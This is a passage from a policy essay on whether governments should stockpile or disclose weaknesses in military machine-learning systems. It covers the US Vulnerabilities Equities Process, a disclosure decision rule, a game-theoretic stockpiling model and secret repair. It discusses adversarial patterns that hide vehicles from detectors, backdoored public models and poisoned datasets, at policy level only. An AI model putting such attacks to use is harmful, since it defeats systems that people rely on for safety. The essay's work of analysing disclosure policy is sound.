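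Fear of imitation should also be weaker to begin with. A 27 cm strip worked on every radar with the Würzburg's wavelength, whoever owned it, and both air forces could test the principle on their own sets. A pattern that fools one machine-learning model may fail on another. If China used painted patterns against American drones, the United States could copy the paint and find that it did not fool Chinese drones. Both countries would have more reason to fear imitation if they had built their detectors from the same public model.

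A radar fooled by chaff and a model fooled by a pattern also need different repairs. The Germans could not change how metal reflects radio waves, so they had to build new equipment for their radars. The owner of a model can retrain it, as RAND did with its radar detector. But an attacker can then compute a new pattern, whereas no other length of strip would have worked much better on a Würzburg. A countermeasure based on physics can therefore stay useful long after everyone knows about it, and military aircraft still carry chaff.

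The Germans also could not miss Window, which covered their screens with thousands of false echoes, and they understood what was happening by the second night. A pattern that hides a vehicle from a model might go unnoticed for months, so a government has more reason to keep such a flaw secret than Britain had in 1942.

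## Whether states will withhold AI weaknesses or fix them

British officials debated chaff at one conference after another, with no set procedure for weighing surprise against protection. The United States now has such a procedure for software flaws. An American agency that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker, who can then repair it for everyone, or withhold it and use it to break into foreign computers. Critics usually call withholding "stockpiling". States face the same choice with weaknesses in AI, except that repairs are often partial or expensive.

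### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Some were so dangerous that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main hacking agency, wanted to tell the makers. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. For example, the Treasury might want a flaw fixed to protect banks while the CIA is using it to read foreign messages.

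The US government's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is an "overriding interest" in using it. The agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or withholding it. Other agencies then have five working days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, where ten departments and agencies have seats, including Defense, State, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can contest the result. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

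The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings.

| Heading | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? How likely is an enemy to find the flaw? Can the maker fix it, and will users install the fix? |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | What can the government gain from the flaw, and does it have another way to get the same result? |
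| Commerce | How would companies react if they learned that the government had known? |
| International partners | How would other governments react? |

Some flaws do not go through the normal review because an agency bought them under a confidentiality agreement or received them from a foreign partner that insists on secrecy. The charter also excludes badly configured equipment, misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design.

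The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can tell users how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw, inform allied governments in secret, or limit how American agencies use the flaw.

The 2017 charter apparently still governs these decisions, but AI has made flaws in ordinary software much easier to find, and a board of busy officials probably can't debate hundreds of them a week. Healey and Daniel argue that the process, which Daniel once oversaw at the White House, must change to handle the expected surge in flaws. The security company Rapid7 also wants it updated. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between attack and defence and calls for national and international coordination.

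The main change so far is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026 to gather reports of software flaws from government and industry and help coordinate fixes. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it does not compel companies to fix anything, and the administration had not specified which agency would run it. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle does not determine which flaws the government may keep secret.

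### Whether a way to fool a model counts as a vulnerability

The charter covers newly discovered flaws "in information systems and technologies" that are not publicly known, but it does not mention machine learning. A targeting model is part of an information system, so a broad reading would cover a flaw that lets a painted pattern hide trucks from the model.

An agency that wanted to avoid the review could still find several arguments in the charter. It could say that the weakness is public and only the pattern is new, since researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. It could call the pattern a misuse of the detector's ordinary features, because the detector only labels the pictures it receives. Or it could argue that a detector with no defence against adversarial examples has no security features by design.

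Britain has a similar exemption. In *Securing AI*, a 2022 policy brief for Georgetown's CSET, Lohn and Hoffman note that the British government does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it thinks fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. They warn that the same logic could leave many machine-learning systems exposed without their users knowing.

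Whether a state withholds a weakness or fixes it should probably depend on the type of weakness. A backdoor in a popular public model fits the charter well because it is a specific defect and the publisher can withdraw the model. A poisoned public dataset fits for the same reason. An adversarial pattern fits less well because the detector's owner has no faulty line of code to correct. If the weakness exists only in a Chinese military drone, the process hardly matters, since nobody expects the US government to notify the manufacturer.

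Private companies haven't settled the question either. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that AI companies differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. A CSET workshop concluded that such weaknesses may not fit the traditional idea of a patchable flaw, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*. The workshop also found that most knowledge of AI's weaknesses still came from laboratories, which makes it hard for company boards to estimate the danger to systems in use.

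### What researchers propose for AI

Early proposals mostly extended existing practice. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford working paper, argues that applying ordinary disclosure policies to machine learning would make organisations more aware of weaknesses they had overlooked.

Lohn and Hoffman think disclosure policies have to change, because ordinary ones depend on the maker issuing a patch. A machine-learning developer may be unable to produce one, or the patch may cost too much or make the model less accurate. A patch against one attack can also help another. For example, a defence against patterns that hide tanks may make it easier to fool the model into detecting tanks that aren't there. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to concentrate on mitigations, such as a second sensor or tighter control over training data, and to inform users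 as well as makers.

Governments and companies sometimes keep a flaw secret because it can't be patched, but users who know about it can still add a sensor, check the results by hand or stop using the system for dangerous tasks.

Lohn and Hoffman also recommend publishing more working attacks. Users often adapt a model to their own data, so a weakness in one copy may be missing from another, and each user may need to try the attack to find out. Lohn and Hoffman consider publication fairly safe because attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. That was a reasonable judgement in 2022, but some attacks do work there. In the ARMOR experiment, a printed patch made cars almost invisible to an unprepared detector. A government could follow the advice for commercial software and still refuse to publish a working attack on a fielded weapon.

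Musser, Lohn and Dempsey's report on a later CSET workshop, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, recommends more public money for open-source security tools. It also recommends that governments provide test beds or make audits possible, since written standards alone won't show how a model behaves under attack.

### Three choices and a simple rule

Suppose a government discovers a pattern that fools a rival's detectors and may fool its own. It has three choices:

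1. withhold the pattern and leave its own systems as they are;
2. keep the pattern secret but repair its own systems;
3. publish the weakness so that everyone can respond.

A simple rule can compare withholding with publishing. Withholding pays when

V > p · s · f · L

where V is the value of surprise, p is the chance that a rival finds the flaw, s is the chance that the government's own systems share it, f is the share of the loss that a fix would prevent, and L is the loss if the rival exploits it. The right-hand side is the average loss that publishing would avert.

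Suppose V = 10, p = 0.3, s = 0.8 and L = 60. Without a fix, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4. The decision then depends on how well the fix works.

| Share of loss a fix prevents (f) | Loss averted by publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.88 | Withhold |
| 0.68 | 9.79 | Withhold, narrowly |
| 0.76 | 10.94 | Publish, narrowly |
| 0.90 | 12.96 | Publish |

The tipping point is f = 10 / 14.4, or about 0.69. The two middle values are the scores on GARD's main measure for the best publicly ranked defences on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. That measure, the share of lost accuracy recovered, is similar to f. The other numbers are invented, so it is a coincidence that these scores fall on either side of the tipping point. But a modest disagreement about the quality of a repair could still reverse the decision, as it does in this example.

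Officials would also have to judge each flaw separately, because a general policy of disclosing or withholding everything would get some cases badly wrong. A weakness in a public model that both armies use might have p = 0.5 and s = 1, so with f = 0.9, publishing would avert a loss of 27. For a weakness in a rival's custom-built radar classifier, p and s might both be 0.1, and publishing would avert a loss of only 0.54.

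V, the expected value of the surprise, is easy to exaggerate. If a surprise would be worth 40 but the pattern has only a one-in-four chance of working when used, V is 10. The people who found the pattern will tend to be optimistic about those odds, and they may be the only people with enough clearance to estimate them.

### What happens when the rival faces the same choice

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although the rival faces the same decision. In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), Moore, Friedman and Procaccia modelled this as a game between two countries that use the same software. Their work was prompted by the creation of US Cyber Command, which would be responsible for both attack and defence.

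In the game, each country decides whether to defend or stockpile if it discovers a particular flaw. Defending means telling the maker, who immediately fixes the flaw for both countries. A country that discovers the flaw does not know whether its rival has already found it. In the payoffs below, δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the harm to each country's public from leaving the flaw open to criminals and others.

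| Outcome | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|
| Someone discloses the flaw | 0 and 0 |
| Only one country has it and stockpiles it | 1 − δ for the holder, −1 − δ for the other |
| Both have it and stockpile it | −δ each |

Moore and colleagues found that mutual disclosure is unstable. If one country always discloses, the other can stockpile safely. Either the first country also finds the flaw and has it fixed, in which case the second loses nothing, or it doesn't, and the second gains an advantage worth 1 − δ. Stockpiling is therefore better unless δ is 1. The simple rule gives the same answer, because a rival that always discloses never exploits a flaw, so p is zero.

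Mutual stockpiling can be stable, depending on how often one country rediscovers what the other has found. Call this chance r. Take two evenly matched countries, and suppose that one of them expects the other to stockpile. Half the time it finds the flaw first, and stockpiling then brings it 1 − δ if the rival never finds the flaw and −δ if the rival does. The other half of the time the rival was first. If the country then rediscovers the flaw, stockpiling costs it δ, while disclosing costs nothing. Stockpiling is at least as good as disclosing when

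½[(1 − r)(1 − δ) − rδ] − ½rδ ≥ 0

which simplifies to

δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r)

| Chance of rediscovery (r) | Largest public harm (δ) at which both still stockpile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

When rediscovery is rare, both countries tolerate great harm to their own citizens in order to stockpile. Moore and colleagues cite a study that found about 8% of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 were rediscovered before disclosure. At that rate, the game predicts heavy stockpiling. When the harm exceeds the limit both will tolerate, one country discloses and the other stockpiles. If their skills differ, the less skilled country is more likely to disclose.

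The model assumes that both countries have the flaw and that the maker can fix it completely, so s and f in the simple rule are both 1. They will often be lower for AI, which gives each country even less reason to disclose. The model also leaves out escalation, failed attacks and third countries.

In a second version of the game, countries use the flaw instead of just storing it, and whoever strikes first wins. The country likely to be faster then always does better by preparing to attack, however skilled its rival. Weaknesses in AI might strengthen this incentive to attack, because a country that expects its rival to soon retrain a model has a reason to use the weakness before it disappears.

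### Hard repairs and shared designs

The best argument for withholding a weakness is that publishing it may help attackers more than defenders. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers. It required training on more than a billion images and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79% to 62%, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Defences have improved since then, but they still reduce accuracy. A government that published a new attack on such models would give every opponent a working method, while defenders would have only a poor fix.

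This argument applies much better to general weaknesses than to a particular trick. RAND's radar detector recovered nearly all of its lost precision after retraining, which would make f about 0.96 for the reflector trick. Other mitigations can also raise f. If retraining prevented 20% of the loss, and a thermal camera or a human check prevented two-thirds of the rest, f would rise from 0.20 to 0.73, enough to change the decision in the illustration.

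But a rival could use a different pattern, and RAND's experiment with small photographs suggests that it may not need to know much about the model to find one. If it can easily compute another pattern, repairing the model against the first prevents little of the loss. A rival may therefore be likely to find some working attack even though fixing any single pattern helps little. Officials who estimate p for the general weakness but f for an individual pattern will overstate the case for publishing.

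Keeping a weakness secret is riskier when both sides use similar designs. If two armies build their detectors on the same public model, an attack on one will often work on the other, so a government that withholds the weakness leaves its own forces exposed. A rival with a copy of that model can also look for the weakness without spying. However, detectors trained on secret images from unusual sensors will have less in common, and even detectors built on the same model may not share a flaw, as Lohn and Hoffman's point about adapted models suggests. A government can test whether an attack works on its own systems, which makes s the easiest of the four factors to estimate.

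Secrets also leak. The 2017 WannaCry attack used an exploit widely believed to have come from the NSA. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed because it relied on Windows XP, which had no patch. Theft can therefore raise p suddenly, even if the flaw was hard to discover.

A pattern painted on a truck is even harder to keep secret once an army uses it, because anyone who photographs the truck has a copy, as happened with Russia's striped trucks.

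### How retraining makes a hoard perish

A pattern designed to fool a model may stop working the next time the owner retrains it, whereas a software flaw can survive for years in a program that nobody updates. The attacker may also have no way to check whether the pattern still works. Suppose a rival retrains every three months and the pattern has a 60% chance of surviving each time. The chance that it still works after a year is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so its expected value as a surprise also falls to about 13% of the original.

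That is less than the 2.88 that publishing averts when f is 0.20, so disclosure is better, even with a poor fix, if the government's own models keep the flaw. But the government probably retrains its models too. If the flaw disappears from them at the same rate, publishing averts only about 0.37, and withholding is still better. Retraining favours disclosure only if the rival's models change faster than the government's, or if the flaw is in something that lasts, such as a shared archive of training images.

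A sensible government would therefore store few finished patterns and collect what it needs to make new ones quickly, such as captured equipment, stand-in models, recordings from enemy sensors and software that computes attacks. SABER is developing some of these tools for tests on American systems. Such tools don't easily fit a process that reviews flaws one at a time, because a general attack tool is not a flaw in any particular product.

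Stockpiles of adversarial patterns would be harder to control than stockpiles of software flaws. The Equities Review Board can order the disclosure of a flaw in a popular program, which mostly settles the matter. If the board disclosed an adversarial pattern, the agency that made it could keep the software used to generate it and compute another the next day.

### Secret repair and the people it leaves out

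The simple rule leaves out secret repair, which often looks better to a defence ministry than either alternative. Moore and colleagues excluded it because they assumed that a private company would fix the software and release the patch to everyone, and they thought a secret patch arranged with the government would make adversaries suspicious. Assuming a public patch is reasonable for Windows but much less so for a military detector, since an army can retrain its own drones without releasing anything publicly.

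In the earlier illustration, suppose f is 0.9 and the possible loss of 60 is made up of 20 for the armed forces and 40 for allies and civilians. For simplicity, the same probabilities apply to both groups.

| Choice | Value of surprise kept | Military loss averted | Allied and civilian loss averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Repair in secret | 10 | 4.32 | 0 | 14.32 |
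| Publish | 0 | 4.32 | 8.64 | 12.96 |

Publishing a weakness is better than withholding it without fixing it, but repairing it secretly is better than either until the possible loss to allies and civilians exceeds about 46. A ministry that ignored these outsiders would value publishing at only 4.32 and would hardly consider it.

If a state secretly fixed a weakness in its own military systems, anyone using a civilian model with the same weakness could remain exposed. Retraining the models in its tanks would not protect the self-driving cars that Draper, GARD's manager, worried about. Companies would have no reason to look for the problem, because the government had not told them about it. In wartime, failures in civilian systems might also affect the armed forces, which depend on civilian ports, roads and hospitals.

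Deciding whether to tell allies is harder. The American charter allows the government to inform them in secret, and an alliance that flies the same drones would have good reason to share repairs. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten allies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A government might avoid this by sending allies a retrained model without explaining what has changed, but they would then have to trust a model they couldn't fully test.

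An enemy can also discover a secret repair. If it captures a drone from before the repair and another from after it, it can look for inputs that fool only the older one. This takes skill, but it could reveal the weakness. Many military models begin as commercial products, and a supplier who learns of a flaw while repairing the army's copy may want to repair every other customer's copy too.

Repairing a weakness in secret solves the dilemma for the armed forces mainly by leaving other people exposed to it. Commerce and Homeland Security have seats on the Equities Review Board partly to represent those people, but this protects them only if the weakness reaches the board, which is doubtful for adversarial patterns.

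### Budgets, classification and the freedom to publish

The organisation that benefits from keeping a weakness secret often doesn't suffer the harm that secrecy causes. Moore and colleagues suspect that cyber commanders underestimate the harm to the public, and suggest a campaign to make commanders aware of it. Funding repairs from the same budget as attacks would be more direct. At present SABER pays for attacks on AI and leaves repairs to each system's developers, who may have no money set aside for them.

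A developer that can afford to fix a weakness may still decide not to. Lohn and Hoffman write that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but did not think it serious enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A military programme office might decide the same about a weakness that no enemy has yet exploited, especially if fixing it would make an image detector less accurate on ordinary images.

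Classification can make repairs worse, because engineers can't train a model against an attack they aren't allowed to know about, and a published defence may reveal which attack prompted it. Göring's ban on mentioning chaff is an extreme example of secrecy hindering protection. If officials keep the best attacks secret, fewer researchers can work on defences, repairs stay poor, and f stays low, which under the rule favours more withholding. Officials may then mistake a low f for a permanent fact about machine learning when earlier secrecy may have partly caused it.

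That is a strong reason to leave general research open, as DARPA did with GARD. A government can restrict what its contractors publish, and SABER requires approval even for unclassified university work. But it can't recall the thousands of papers that civilians have already published or stop foreign researchers from writing more. Wider restrictions would probably slow defensive work at home more than attacks abroad. The tools and test beds that Musser and colleagues recommend would instead help defensive work, by making repairs better and disclosure more worthwhile.

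Openness also has drawbacks, but researchers could reduce them by warning affected developers before publishing a new attack, as security researchers do. The case for openness does not cover details of a fielded weapon, such as its sensor settings or the exact pattern that defeats it.

### Restricted disclosure in cryptography

A current example shows how a discoverer can warn the public without publishing an attack. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The case is only a parallel, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics of the cryptography and are not ways to fool an AI model.

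The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they advised the public to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Their approach resembles the charter's middle option of giving people a way to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

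Partial disclosure also caused some trouble. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. People who know a weakness exists but can't examine it have to rely on other people's claims about how serious it is.

In this example, two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. If capable AI makes independent discovery more common, the chance of rediscovery, r, will rise well above the 8% in the old Microsoft figures, and the game by Moore and colleagues predicts less stockpiling. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

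Cryptographers could recommend a replacement because one already existed. The owner of a vulnerable image detector has no equivalent standard to adopt, so a warning without details would be less useful. An army could still respond to the warning by adding a radar or keeping a person in the loop.

The case also shows that governments no longer decide alone whether to withhold a flaw or fix it. In *What's the best way to defend against AI hacking*, the think tank CEPA points out that when a private company controls the model that finds a flaw, disputes arise over who should decide whether, when and to whom to disclose it. The charter covers flaws the government learns about, but gives it no general power to make a company disclose its findings. A company that discovered a weakness in military detectors could therefore face pressure from its government to keep it secret and from its other customers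 to disclose it.

### Evidence of AI stockpiles

There appears to be no direct public evidence that any state has a stockpile of AI weaknesses. No government has acknowledged one, and no collection of adversarial patterns or backdoors is known to have leaked, as the NSA's software exploits did.

Indirect evidence makes it plausible that the United States is stockpiling AI weaknesses. The country has long withheld software flaws, has a formal process that permits this, and could use SABER's tools against foreign systems. The evidence for China is weaker. PLA authors recommend attacks on an adversary's AI, but the public procurement records contain no order for a tool to carry them out. None of this proves that either country has found a weakness in the other's fielded models and kept it for a war.

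Official reporting would probably not reveal such a stockpile. The American charter provides for an annual report on the process, but only a summary has to be unclassified, and the charter doesn't require a separate count for AI. An agency that regarded adversarial patterns as outside the charter would not have to submit them.

Recent wars provide a little evidence that states do not hold large stockpiles of effective attacks. The stripes on Russia's trucks look like an improvised response to a new drone, not a pattern that specialists had prepared and tested in secret. But a pattern that worked perfectly might go unnoticed, and a government might save its best attacks for a more important war.
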